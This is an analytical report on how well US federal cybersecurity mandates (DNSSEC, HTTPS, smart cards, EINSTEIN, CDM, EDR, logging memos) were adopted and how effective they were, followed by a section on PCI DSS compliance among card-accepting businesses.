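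The operators of .gov signed the top-level domain in February 2009, a month late. Agencies had signed less than 30 per cent of their own domains by their deadline, according to *DNSSEC Deployment in the .gov TLD* (Rose, 2012), a talk by a NIST engineer. Secure64, which sells DNS products, checked 360 agencies and found that only 20 per cent had signed, according to The Register's *80% of fed sites miss DNS Security deadline* (2010).

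The order still had an effect. Nine months after the deadline, a company called Internet Identity surveyed 2,941 .gov domains and could validate signatures on 421 of the 1,185 federal ones, or 36 per cent, as Route Fifty's *DNSSEC spreads slowly through government domains* (2010) reported. Most of the other 1,756 domains belonged to state and local governments, which OMB could not command. Dark Reading's *New report shows DNSSEC adoption slow within the .gov community* puts the share for all .gov domains at 15 per cent, or about 440. That leaves about 20 signed domains outside the order, or around 1 per cent.

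This comparison is better than those available for most security mandates, because both groups used the same top-level domain, which its operators had already signed. State and local governments often have smaller technical staffs, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between 36 per cent and 1 per cent.

### What helped agencies catch up

In April 2011, the council of federal chief information officers set up a volunteer group, the DNSSEC Tiger Team, to find out what was delaying agencies. *Progress of DNS Security Deployment in the Federal Government* (Rose, 2012) reports that the team first had to work out who was responsible for DNS at each agency, which was especially hard where the agency had outsourced its network. The team then provided training and a private email list where administrators could ask questions they might not want to ask in public. DHS began scanning federal domains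 and sending weekly reports to administrators and monthly ones to agencies' chief information officers.

By March 2012, agencies had signed 910 domains, or 54 per cent of the total. By October 2014, the share was about 82 per cent, according to Rose's *DNSSEC Deployment in the .gov TLD* (2014).

Part of that last increase came from closing domains. The 2012 figures imply about 1,685 federal domains, and by October 2014 only 1,393 remained. The number signed therefore grew from 910 to about 1,140. If agencies had kept the closed domains and left them unsigned, the share would have reached only 68 per cent. Closing an unneeded domain also secures it, but it takes less skill than signing one and keeping the signature valid.

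Keeping signatures valid was a separate problem. Administrators must renew signatures before they expire and, when they change a domain's key, give the new fingerprint to the operators of .gov. If either step goes wrong, resolvers that check signatures treat the real site as a forgery and won't send visitors there, a risk that agencies avoided if they ignored the order. In January 2012, NASA mishandled a key change, and nasa.gov became unreachable for customers of Comcast, then the only major US internet provider checking signatures for all its customers.

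NIST's scans found 72 errors in April 2011 and 15 a year later, although agencies had signed more domains by then. Some of the early errors had lasted almost four weeks. Rose gives much of the credit to the DHS reports, along with the advice administrators gave each other and their growing use of automatic renewal. But NIST helped lead the Tiger Team, so Rose was not a neutral judge, and all of these changes came at about the same time. Manual work clearly caused many of the errors, since they increased around the holidays, when administrators were away.

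By 2014, administrators who had set up DNSSEC were leaving, and their successors did not know the procedures. Three years later, the think tank ITIF (2017) tested 297 federal websites and still found DNSSEC errors on 30 of them.

### Signatures that few resolvers checked

A signature protects visitors only if their resolver checks it, and OMB had no power over most of the world's resolvers. *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* tested more than 59,000 resolvers and found that about 82 per cent asked for DNSSEC records, but only 12 per cent tried to validate them.

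If that 12 per cent also applied to people looking up federal websites, signing 82 per cent of federal domains would have protected about 10 per cent of lookups (0.82 × 0.12). The estimate is rough because some resolvers serve millions of people and others very few, but it shows how agencies could reach a high compliance rate while most of their visitors gained nothing.

Outside government, few owners signed their domains. Chung and colleagues found keys on 0.6 per cent of .com domains and 1.0 per cent of .org domains in December 2016. Of the signed domains they studied across .com, .net and .org, 31 per cent lacked some of the records that a resolver needs to validate them.

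### Putting federal websites on HTTPS

In June 2015, OMB's *The HTTPS-Only Standard* required agencies to encrypt connections to all their public websites. New sites had to use HTTPS from launch, and existing ones had to switch by 31 December 2016. Agencies also had to turn on HSTS, a setting that tells browsers to use only encrypted connections to a site and stops users from clicking past warnings about its certificate. A public dashboard showed each agency's progress from the start.

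*Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017), by 18F, a technology team inside the General Services Administration (GSA), measured about 1,000 main .gov domains at the deadline. It compared the results with those of a Mozilla engineer's study of the million most popular websites. The table also includes a Fox News figure for the share of federal domains that enforced HTTPS by automatically sending visitors to the encrypted version.

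| | Federal .gov domains, December 2016 | Top million websites, October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Support HTTPS | 75% | 33% |
| Enforce HTTPS | 61% | 13% |
| Use HSTS | 43% | 3% |

Three-quarters of federal domains supported HTTPS, but OMB had also required HSTS, so at most 43 per cent fully complied on time.

These figures don't cover the whole government either. Rates were lower on the about 26,000 subdomains that 18F could find, and no agency had a complete list of the others. But many of the subdomains were abandoned or used only for testing, and the busiest sites had done better. 18F thought agencies were probably encrypting a clear majority of their web traffic.

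Federal agencies adopted HTTPS faster than other websites, though some might have converted without a mandate because HTTPS was spreading everywhere in those years. Support on the agencies' main domains rose from 30 per cent to 75 per cent in 18 months, a gain of about 45 percentage points. Among the top million sites, support had reached only 33 per cent by October 2016, so it could have risen by at most 33 points since June 2015. The actual rise was smaller because many of those sites already supported HTTPS in June 2015.

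The top million websites include many small businesses and foreign sites, so they are an imperfect comparison group. A sharp rise in December 2016, especially in HSTS, is more direct evidence that the deadline mattered. 18F, which was part of GSA, concluded that the policy had been essential. GSA was responsible for helping agencies comply, so it had reason to say this, but its data support the claim fairly well.

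DHS repeated the HTTPS requirement in its 2017 directive on email and websites. In September 2020, the government began adding every new .gov domain to a list built into web browsers, according to the security company Sophos. Browsers refuse unencrypted connections to domains on the list, so a new site is practically useless without HTTPS. This enforces the requirement without a deadline or compliance report.

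OMB's memo acknowledges that HTTPS does not stop anyone from breaking into the web server itself. The memo also gives no estimate of how often attackers were intercepting visits to federal websites, so there is no baseline for working out how many interceptions the order prevented.

### Why HTTPS spread across the web and DNSSEC did not

Every common browser already supported HTTPS, so a website's owner could protect nearly all visitors by changing one server. A domain owner who uses DNSSEC has to wait for internet providers to start checking signatures, and providers have little reason to check while so few domains are signed.

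Powerful companies also pushed for HTTPS. In late 2016, Google announced that its Chrome browser would label some unencrypted sites "not secure". Customers could see that label and complain. Hardly anyone notices when a site has no DNSSEC signature, but a broken signature can take the whole site offline.

HTTPS also became cheap and automatic, as site owners could get free certificates from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service whose software renews them. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) compares DNSSEC today to the web before such automation, because domain owners still have to complete several confusing steps by hand, often with more than one company. Some country domains, such as Switzerland's .ch, have automated the work. The operators of .com, which has 42 per cent of the world's domains, would need permission to do the same from ICANN, the body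 that coordinates the domain name system.

Success with HTTPS may have weakened the case for DNSSEC. If a forged DNS answer sends someone to a fake bank site, the site normally can't produce a valid certificate for the bank's name, so the browser displays a warning. DNSSEC still guards against other attacks, but HTTPS had already dealt with the one that worried most website owners.

By 2025, only 7 per cent of domains had a complete DNSSEC link to the level above, according to APNIC, and the validation rate was 36 per cent. Some countries did much better. CircleID (2023) reported that about 60 per cent of Dutch (.nl) domains used DNSSEC by early 2023, apparently because of incentives, including financial ones. The Czech, Norwegian and Swedish country domains had also passed 50 per cent.

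Hosting companies can greatly increase adoption because they manage domains in bulk. Chung and colleagues found that a few of them accounted for much of the growth in DNSSEC. One provider turned it on for 11,026 .org domains in about two weeks, roughly twelve times as many domains as all federal agencies had signed in the three and a half years after OMB's order. A government that wants to change a setting across the internet may achieve more by persuading a few hosting companies than by ordering its own agencies to set an example.

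### Eleven years of smart cards

The federal effort to replace passwords began before either encryption order. In August 2004, President George W. Bush signed Homeland Security Presidential Directive 12, which required a standard smart card for federal employees and contractors. They were supposed to use it to enter buildings and log in to computers, where a card combined with a PIN counts as multi-factor authentication.

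Agencies issued the cards much faster than they put them to use. OMB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2014) reported that agencies had issued almost 5.4 million, but Route Fifty's *HSPD-12 at 10 years* (2014) reported that few people were taking full advantage of them. Many employees showed a card to enter the building but still logged in to their computers with a password.

In 2011, 66 per cent of government accounts required a card to log in to the agency's network, up from 55 per cent the year before, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies met 77 percent of cyber requirements in 2011*. Another 22 per cent accepted a card but did not require one. An optional card does little for security, because someone with a stolen password can log in without it.

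Those percentages included the Defense Department, which has a huge number of users and had adopted its own card early. Civilian agencies were far behind. In the spring of 2015, more than ten years after the directive, only 42 per cent of their users logged in with a card.

OMB had tried to speed up adoption in February 2011 by telling every agency to write a policy requiring the cards for access to its buildings, networks and systems. In 2013, White House and DHS officials met with seven agencies that had various security weaknesses. The agencies blamed old systems, scattered budgets, a shortage of skilled staff and their own culture.

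The delay probably did harm. In the year to September 2014, 52 per cent of federal cyber incidents were related to weak authentication or could have been prevented by strong authentication, according to SecureIDNews' *U.S. Federal agencies lagging with PIV, strong authentication* (2015). "Related to" is a loose category, so the number of incidents that cards would have stopped may be much smaller.

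### The 2015 cybersecurity sprint

In June 2015 the government disclosed that intruders had stolen personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency. That month the federal chief information officer started a 30-day "cybersecurity sprint". Agencies had to search their systems for signs of known attackers, patch critical flaws immediately, tighten the rules for administrators' accounts and greatly speed up the adoption of multi-factor authentication.

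During the sprint, the share of civilian users logging in with cards rose from 42 per cent to 72 per cent, according to OMB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2016). By 16 November it had reached 81 per cent. Agencies reported these numbers themselves, but the rise is too large for overcounting alone to explain. Earlier, the government-wide rate had taken a year to rise 11 points.

The sprint relied on technology that agencies already had. They had spent the previous decade checking people's backgrounds, issuing cards and buying equipment, so many of them could make rapid progress by setting accounts to reject passwords. A 30-day sprint in 2005 would have failed because most employees had no card. The 2004 directive therefore deserves some of the credit for the progress in 2015.

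Agencies had lacked pressure to finish. The sprint gave them a deadline only weeks away and a percentage that officials could compare across agencies. OMB had set up a new cybersecurity unit, with extra money from Congress, and held 14 detailed reviews of agencies that fiscal year, up from four the year before. It also assembled a team of more than 100 specialists from civilian, military and intelligence agencies to review federal security. Agency heads also wanted to avoid having to explain another theft of personnel records to Congress. The breach, the deadline and the extra oversight came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

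Patching improved over the same months. When DHS issued BOD 15-01 in May 2015, its scans showed 363 critical flaws on agencies' internet-facing systems, and by early December there were three.

The rapid progress with cards did not last. OMB's report for 2016 again put the share of users on cards at 81 per cent, this time for the whole government. The remaining accounts were presumably the difficult ones, such as those on old systems that could not read a card.

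Any effect on break-ins is also hard to find. Agencies reported 77,183 incidents in fiscal year 2015, 10 per cent more than the year before, but most of that year came before the sprint. The 2016 report listed 30,899 incidents that had compromised information or systems, but OMB had changed what it counted, so the two totals cannot be compared directly.

An agency could make good progress with the cards and still have serious weaknesses elsewhere. In November 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general praised the department's "major success" with the cards in the title of an audit, but also warned of continuing problems in other areas of security (Scovel (2015), in *FISMA 2015*).

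### From counting users to protecting applications

The 81 per cent figure counts people who use a card to reach their agency's network. It does not measure how many systems inside that network still accept a password. An employee might log in with a card and then open an old payroll application with a password that an attacker could steal.

In May 2021, President Biden issued a broader mandate, Executive Order 14028, which gave civilian agencies 180 days to adopt MFA and encrypt data in storage and in transit. Agencies had to report their progress every 60 days until they finished. The White House may have wanted such frequent reports because progress under the 2004 directive had been slow. The head of any agency that missed the deadline had to explain why in writing, so an agency could comply with this part of the order without meeting the deadline.

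OMB followed in January 2022 with a "zero trust" strategy. Zero trust means that users should not be trusted just because they are inside the agency's network. OMB told agencies to require MFA when staff open each application and set a target of September 2024 for phishing-resistant methods.

Many common forms of MFA don't protect against phishing. If an employee types a password and a six-digit code into a fake login page, the attacker can pass both to the real site within seconds. A smart card or security key can prevent this by tying the login to the real site's address, so that a response given to the fake site won't work on the real one. An agency that had sent everyone codes by text message could therefore have met an ordinary MFA requirement in 2021 and still had most of the work left to do under the new strategy.

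### A tighter standard in Australia

Australia shows how such a change can affect compliance figures. Its government requires most federal bodies to follow the Essential Eight, a set of security measures that includes MFA, patching and regular backups. The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that maintains the standard, defines several maturity levels for each measure, and these bodies must reach level two on all eight.

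In 2023, 25 per cent of them reported that they had done so. The Directorate tightened the standard that November, among other changes requiring phishing-resistant MFA at level two. In 2024 the share fell to 15 per cent.

Federal bodies had not necessarily become easier to attack. Some had probably improved their security, but by less than the standard had risen. The overall share also exaggerates small changes, as the count of fully compliant agencies did under the 2017 email and web directive. If bodies passed or failed each measure independently, a drop in each pass rate from 84 per cent to 79 would cut the overall share from 25 per cent to 15. But a weak organisation tends to fail several measures at once, so the real pass rates may have been quite different.

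A government could avoid an embarrassing drop in its compliance rate by leaving an old standard unchanged. The rate would then probably rise while attackers found ways around the outdated methods. Publishing results under both the old and new standards for a year or two would be more informative, because the public could see whether security had slipped or the requirements had become stricter.

### Deadlines for post-quantum encryption

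Governments are now setting deadlines for a much larger change, the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that HTTPS, DNSSEC and smart cards rely on. Spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have such a machine, so some secrets need better protection long before then. NIST published its first three main standards for quantum-resistant cryptography in August 2024.

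The US dates are spread over many years:

- **January 2027:** The National Security Agency set this date for new equipment in national security systems to support quantum-resistant methods, with some exceptions.
- **January 2030:** A January 2025 executive order set this as the latest date for agencies to support TLS 1.3, the version of the web's encryption protocol that the new methods need.
- **2035:** A 2022 White House memorandum set this as the goal for removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible from federal systems. In draft guidance from November 2024, NIST also proposed banning the vulnerable methods after 2035.

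Websites will probably be the easiest systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption, for the same reasons that HTTPS spread. Browser makers and large hosting companies can update software for millions of people without their noticing. Google began turning on a quantum-resistant method by default in Chrome in 2024. An agency that uses a large hosting company may need to do very little.

Smart cards, old equipment and DNSSEC will be harder. Replacing a card system means changing cards, readers and software that have to work together. Quantum-resistant signatures are much larger than today's, which is awkward for DNS, a system built for short messages. Domain owners would again depend on internet providers to update their resolvers.

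A distant deadline is especially risky when the work involves replacing equipment. Agencies had 18 months to convert their websites to HTTPS and left much of the work until the last month, which was possible because changing a web server's settings is quick. An agency that waits until 2034 to replace thousands of devices will be in the same position as those that had 45 days to secure their firewalls in 2016 and needed up to two years. Yearly targets for replacing equipment, with money to pay for it, would be more useful than a reminder near the deadline.

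Agencies also need to know what they own. Since 2023, OMB has required them to inventory their vulnerable cryptography every year. That is a sensible start, because the Tiger Team had trouble finding out who ran each agency's DNS and 18F could not get a full list of federal websites.

Officials will then have to decide what counts as finished. A system might support quantum-resistant encryption but still accept the older, weaker kind from any computer that requests it, and an attacker may be able to force the system to use the weaker kind. Federal login accounts had the same problem in 2011, when more than a fifth of them accepted a smart card but also accepted a password instead.

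## Monitoring tools that agencies were ordered to install

Since 2007 the US government has ordered civilian agencies to use several tools that monitor their internet connections, list their machines, look for suspicious behaviour on each machine and store records of what happened. These tools protect an agency only if they recognise an attack and someone acts on the alarm, whereas a login system that requires a smart card rejects a stolen password automatically. Agencies have installed many of the tools, often late. GAO's audits found persistent problems with the tools' data and alarms, and contain no estimate of how many intrusions the tools stopped.

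### EINSTEIN

DHS started EINSTEIN in 2003 to record traffic between agencies and the internet, including which addresses communicated and when. A second version, introduced in 2009, also compares the traffic with "signatures", patterns taken from known attacks, such as a string of code from a particular virus. When traffic matches a signature, the system alerts DHS analysts, who can warn the agency. Under a third version, from 2013, internet providers automatically block some malicious traffic.

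Signatures catch known attacks well but can miss new methods and sufficiently altered old ones. NIST therefore recommends also comparing traffic with a record of normal activity and investigating anything unusual. GAO's *DHS Needs to Enhance Capabilities, Improve Planning* (2016) found that EINSTEIN relied on signatures alone. DHS had spent more than $1.2 billion on the programme by the end of fiscal year 2014.

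In 2007, OMB ordered almost all agencies to adopt the EINSTEIN detection system. Congress gave EINSTEIN a firmer legal basis in the Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2015, which required DHS to offer detection and blocking to every agency and to keep improving both. *Senate Report 114-378* describes the act as partly an effort to improve "perimeter security".

When GAO reported in 2016, all 23 major civilian agencies were sending at least some traffic through EINSTEIN's detection sensors, but only five were receiving any blocking service. By 2018, 15 agencies were using all three of EINSTEIN's main capabilities, according to FCW's *GAO* (2018). Thirteen said that some of their traffic still bypassed the system.

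GAO tested EINSTEIN's signatures against 489 flaws published in 2014 in five common programs: Adobe Acrobat, Flash, Internet Explorer, Java and Microsoft Office. The signatures at least partly covered 29 of the flaws, or about 6 per cent.

That figure may make the system look worse than it was. CISA later found that attackers had used 4 per cent of all known flaws. If the same share applied to these 489, attackers were using about 20 of them, and 29 well-chosen signatures could in principle have covered them all. But DHS would have had trouble checking whether it had chosen well, because its software for managing signatures did not link them to published flaws.

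DHS officials replied that agencies' own security products could deal with common flaws. They said EINSTEIN was mainly meant to stop foreign governments' hackers, who often exploit flaws that nobody else knows about. GAO also checked 12 advanced threats, the kind such hackers pose, and found reasonable coverage of eight and partial coverage of four. That is a much better result, but the officials also told GAO that there was no way to identify an unknown flaw until someone announced it, so a system that uses only signatures is weakest against the attackers DHS most wanted to stop.

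The officials also said that EINSTEIN gave every agency a basic level of protection and gave DHS a view of attacks across the government. The protection probably added little for agencies with good commercial systems, which DHS acknowledged were likely to have more signatures than EINSTEIN, but it helped agencies with weak defences more. The wider view is harder to replace, because an agency's own tools can't detect attacks on other agencies.

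That view helps only if DHS's warnings arrive and agencies can use them. DHS believed it had sent five agencies 74 EINSTEIN warnings in fiscal year 2014, but the agencies had records of only 56. They said seven of those were false alarms and 31 were timely and useful. Those 31 are about 42 per cent of the warnings DHS believed it had sent.

DHS's own performance figures were more flattering. They showed that EINSTEIN monitored 88.5 per cent of the major agencies' internet traffic, and that analysts took an average of 18 minutes to notify an agency of an incident. Neither figure measures how many attacks the system missed.

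CyberScoop reported that EINSTEIN still couldn't scan encrypted traffic two years later. The government's order to put federal websites on HTTPS had presumably added to this traffic. The federal chief information officer had also sent Congress a report without the required assessments of whether EINSTEIN could block advanced attackers and how its costs and benefits compared with those of commercial products.

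### The SolarWinds intrusion

Foreign spies went undiscovered for about nine months in the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, which exploited software that many agencies used to manage their networks. DHS had said EINSTEIN was meant for this kind of attack. But EINSTEIN relied on signatures of known attacks, and nobody could write one for this campaign before it was identified. Because any new attack poses the same problem, EINSTEIN would have been a poor defence even if every agency had sent all its traffic through the sensors.

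Agencies' own tools did not expose the spies in those months either, so the episode does not show that commercial products would have done better. But it does show that a high adoption rate is weak evidence of protection from a new attack.

Afterwards, 18 of the 23 major agencies wrote reports on what they had learned, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023). In 14 of the reports, agencies called for changes in areas such as incident response, logging and patching. In 2022 CISA defended EINSTEIN as effective against known threats, but said it was modernising the system to keep up with new threats and agencies' growing use of cloud services.

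### Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation

EINSTEIN monitors the edge of an agency's network, while Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a programme DHS set up in 2012, covers the inside. CDM's tools find the devices and software on the network, look for known flaws and compare each machine's settings with a secure standard. The results go to a dashboard at the agency, which feeds a federal dashboard at CISA. If the data are good, officials can quickly see which agencies have machines with a newly discovered flaw.

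OMB requires agencies to report at least 90 per cent of their government-issued equipment through CDM. DHS pays to install the tools, and most agencies then pay to run them. In 2020 DHS estimated the total cost through 2031 at $10.9 billion.

The programme ran years late. DHS bought the first set of tools, which track devices, software, settings and flaws, in fiscal year 2015. By June 2018 only eight of the 23 major agencies had fully installed them, according to MeriTalk. DHS had promised to deliver all of the second set, which monitors users and their permissions, by the end of fiscal year 2016. It began deploying those tools only the following year, GAO found, and two agencies had finished installing them by June 2018. GAO blamed the slow progress partly on DHS's delays in delivering the tools.

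Installing the tools did not guarantee accurate data. GAO's *DHS and Selected Agencies Need to Address Shortcomings* (2020) found that the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration had each installed most of the tools, but none had met all the key requirements. GAO had chosen the three from the agencies furthest along in acquiring the tools, so others may well have been doing worse.

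In part of one agency's network, the monitoring tools gave about 40 per cent of devices at least two identifiers each. If each of those devices is counted twice, a network of 1,000 devices appears to have 1,400. Percentages based on that total, such as the share of machines with a certain patch, may also be wrong. At the Small Business Administration, the software-tracking tools made machines malfunction and crash, so the agency did not use them.

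DHS also scored agencies on how closely their settings matched the federal standard, and the score affected what some of them worked on. The FAA was supposed to record where its own systems needed different settings, but gave this low priority because it did not count towards the score. The Indian Health Service skipped the federal comparison and compared machines with its own list of settings, which its staff found more useful.

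Even so, the three agencies reported that CDM had improved their knowledge of their networks and revealed hardware they did not know they had.

In a survey for GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), 22 of the 23 agencies said CDM helped reduce their exposure to attack, and 14 said it had improved their response to incidents. GAO concluded that CDM was meeting its goals in both areas. The survey recorded the opinions of officials who run the tools and did not count intrusions that CDM had prevented.

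Twenty of the 23 agencies still reported trouble with data quality or with combining data from different sources, and 16 had problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices. CDM was also supposed to automate agencies' annual security reports, but seven agencies said they had to correct the data by hand, three of them every time. CISA said it had a plan to improve data quality and helped agencies fix errors, but that it had neither the authority nor the ability to work inside every agency's systems.

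### Endpoint detection

In 2021, Executive Order 14028 required civilian agencies to adopt endpoint detection and response (EDR), along with MFA and encryption. EDR software records activity on endpoints, which are devices on the network such as laptops, phones and servers. It looks for signs of an attack and can respond automatically, for example by disconnecting an infected laptop from the network. It can catch some attacks that a sensor at the network's edge would miss, such as an intruder moving from one office computer to another.

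OMB told agencies to install endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools on at least 80 per cent of their government-issued equipment by the end of September 2023. By August, all 23 major agencies had started and 16 reported meeting the target, according to GAO. Agencies adopted EDR faster than they had adopted Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) tools. Some already had EDR products, and CISA had set aside $257 million of the $650 million it received from Congress in 2021 to help agencies with CDM and EDR.

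An agency with 50,000 devices could meet an 80 per cent target and still leave 10,000 unprotected, and those may include the old or unusual machines that are hardest to defend. An intruder who gets in through one of them and needs to move through the network will probably reach a protected machine eventually. Whether anyone notices depends on the software's settings and the staff watching it, and the coverage figure does not measure either of these.

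OMB also wanted CISA to be able to look for attackers across the whole government. In October 2021, OMB gave agencies 90 days to give CISA access to their EDR systems or discuss how they would do so. GAO found that by March 2025, only five of the 23 major agencies had fully connected to CISA's access programme and another five had partly connected. CISA could not use the programme to search the other 13 agencies' machines for an attacker it had found elsewhere, even if those agencies had excellent EDR of their own.

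CISA officials told GAO that connecting agencies was a priority but that agencies had to be willing to take part. That condition is odd, because OMB's order more than three years earlier said agencies "shall" provide access.

### Event logs and the missed 2023 deadline

An event log records activity on a system, such as who logged in, which files they opened and where they sent data. Logs can trigger alarms during an attack, and they are often the best way to find out afterwards what an intruder did. But if an agency keeps its logs for only three months and discovers an attack after nine months, it no longer has the record of how the attackers got in.

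In August 2021 OMB issued a memo, M-21-31, that sorted agencies into four tiers. Those at tier 0 had not fully met the most important logging requirements. Agencies had a year to reach tier 1, 18 months to reach tier 2 and two years to reach tier 3, which required logging everything on OMB's list.

By the final deadline in August 2023, three of the 23 major agencies were at tier 3, three were at tier 1 and 17 were still at tier 0, according to GAO. The three that succeeded were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration largely credited work they had begun before the memo, which suggests that two years was too short for an agency starting from scratch.

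Seventeen agencies cited a lack of money or other resources, and 17 said they needed more storage. Twelve had technical problems, such as old systems, and eight were short of staff. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and expected to need 70 to comply, which would increase a year's stored logs from about 2,600 terabytes to about 25,600. One official estimated that compliance would take more than nine years unless the official's agency got enough money for extra contractors.

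As with the 2017 email and web directive, all-or-nothing scoring hid a lot of progress. An agency stayed at tier 0 until all its systems met the tier 1 requirements, and one agency was still at tier 0 with 98 per cent of the work done.

OMB and CISA had tried to help agencies by running workshops, answering technical questions and publishing advice on which logs to collect first. GAO accepted that agencies faced obstacles but urged them to meet the requirements in full, because without complete logs they might fail to detect or investigate an attack.

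### The 2026 replacement

On 22 May 2026, OMB cancelled the 2021 requirements and issued a new memo, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). Vought, OMB's director, wrote that the old memo had improved agencies' basic abilities, but that storing huge amounts of data "without clear utility" had been neither practical nor cost-effective for most agencies.

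Under the new memo, agencies must collect the logs they need to spot attacks as they happen and investigate them afterwards. Each agency writes its own logging plan, based on a technical guide from CISA and a minimum list of activities to record. Agencies report the percentage of their systems at each of several levels, so one low-scoring system no longer reduces the whole agency's rating to zero. Each system's own rating is still the lowest of its scores in five areas.

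OMB gave CISA until 20 August 2026 to publish the guide, and agencies' deadlines run from its publication. The dates in the table are calculated as if CISA published it on that day. The fourth column is the product of the second and third, because agencies need logs only for devices in their inventories.

| Level | Devices in the inventory | Inventoried devices with logs | Minimum share of all devices with logs | Required logging covered by alerts | Deadline |
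|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 35% | Under 50% | 18 December 2026 |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 50–70% | 16 February 2027 |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 81% | At least 70% | 6 July 2027 |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 90% | At least 95% | None |

The alert column is the biggest improvement. To reach the upper levels, an agency must turn its logs into alarms that staff can act on, not just store them. At level 3, it must also routinely test and adjust those alarms. Few other federal security mandates come this close to requiring effective use. But OMB does not require agencies to report how many real or simulated attacks their alarms catch.

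Agencies have only 320 days from the guide's publication to reach level 3, less than half the time they had to reach the top tier under the old memo. They start with better logs than they had in 2021 and have less to store, but many of their shortages of money and staff may remain.

The memo is also inconsistent about storage. Under its minimum requirements, logs must stay immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Level 3 requires them to be immediately searchable for only three months, and the six-month rule appears at level 4, which has no deadline. An agency could therefore reach level 3, the compulsory level, on time while breaking one of the minimum requirements.

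CyberScoop reported that one observer praised the new approach, while an analyst worried that cancelling the old memo before the new rules were in place could do harm. Based on the dates in the table, agencies would have no binding logging level to meet for almost seven months.

The new percentages also depend on the device inventories that agencies build with tools such as CDM. If an inventory leaves out a server, that server's missing logs won't lower the agency's logging score. If it lists the same laptop twice, the score may be wrong in either direction. Agencies assess their own progress, so they will have to find these errors themselves.

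## The payment card industry's security standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a private rulebook that applies worldwide, requires outside checks, whereas federal agencies mostly grade their own progress on logging. Businesses that take card payments are supposed to pass regular scans by an outside company, and the largest must also let an assessor inspect their systems. Yet assessors often find that businesses have let some required protections lapse, and researchers have obtained certificates for an online shop they had deliberately made insecure.

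### A private rule enforced through contracts

Five card brands (Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB) formed the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard but leaves enforcement to the brands. According to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data*, the bank that handles a merchant's card payments must make sure the merchant complies. The merchant has to send the bank proof of compliance to keep the account it needs to take cards.

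The version in force until March 2024 had 12 main requirements, which contained 79 controls and 417 test procedures. They covered areas such as firewalls, encryption, staff training and locks on doors. Many were prescriptive, including a rule to install critical patches within a month.

When a merchant breaks the rules, Visa can charge a penalty to the merchant's bank. The bank must pay it and must not tell the merchant that the penalty came from Visa, but it may still pass the cost on to the merchant. Ground Labs, a software company, listed fines of $25,000 a month for the largest merchants and $5,000 for the next tier, which merchants would pay through their banks from January 2015. For a business with six million card payments a year, $25,000 a month is 5 cents a payment, far less than it would lose if it could no longer take cards.

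Three US states have written parts of this private system into law. In 2007, Minnesota banned businesses from storing certain sensitive card data and made violators pay banks' costs for replacing cards after a breach. Washington passed a similar law in 2010, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. Nevada went further in 2009, requiring businesses that accept cards to follow the whole standard. InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009) quotes the law as requiring the "current version", so the council can change what Nevada businesses must do without a vote by the legislature. In return, the law gives businesses that comply some protection from liability after a breach.

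### How a business proves that it complies

How much proof of compliance a business must give depends on how many card payments it takes. Each card brand sets its own levels, but *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) gives typical thresholds. Level 1 merchants, with more than six million payments a year, need an on-site audit by a council-approved assessor. Level 2 starts at one million payments, and some of these merchants need an audit too. Level 3 starts at 20,000, and level 4 covers all smaller merchants. Merchants at levels 3 and 4 fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pay an approved company to scan their internet-facing systems every quarter.

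Most merchants are small, so the system relies heavily on self-attestation. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most thorough merchant questionnaire. They also found no direct legal penalty for lying on the questionnaire, although a card brand may fine the merchant if a breach later exposes the lie.

A business that has a legitimate technical or commercial reason for not meeting a requirement as written can use a "compensating control", an alternative that deals with the same risk. This helps a shop with old equipment that it can't replace quickly. About a quarter of the businesses in Verizon's 2023 data used at least one compensating control.

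Visa also exempts some merchants from having to show that they follow the standard, though they must still follow it. Merchants qualify if at least 75 per cent of their transactions go through chip-card terminals or certain other secure systems.

### How many businesses stay compliant

Verizon, the telecoms company, also sells PCI assessments and has published compliance figures since 2010. The figures in its *2024 Payment Security Report* come from interim checks, which assessors carry out some months before a business's annual assessment. Nearly all the businesses had passed an earlier assessment, so the figures measure how many had kept every protection in place since then.

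| Year | Businesses meeting every requirement | Average share of controls failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The share of fully compliant businesses halved between 2019 and 2023, but the share of failed controls fell from 7.7 to 4.5 per cent, so the average business was closer to full compliance.

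The samples also changed substantially. Verizon's 2019 figure came from 334 reports covering 60 countries, according to American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount*. The number of requirements that assessors checked in later years implies only about 35 reports in 2022 and 65 in 2023. On that basis, the fall from 32 to 14 per cent was from about 11 businesses to about nine, in a sample that had nearly doubled. Six assessment companies, including Verizon, supplied the reports. All of the reports concern businesses that had an outside assessor, so they provide little evidence about small shops.

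Verizon thinks preparing for version 4.0 of the standard probably contributed to the 2023 drop. Assessors were still testing businesses against the old version that year, so the test had not become harder, unlike in Australia, where the government had tightened its MFA standard. Staff may have neglected the old rules while they got ready for the new ones.

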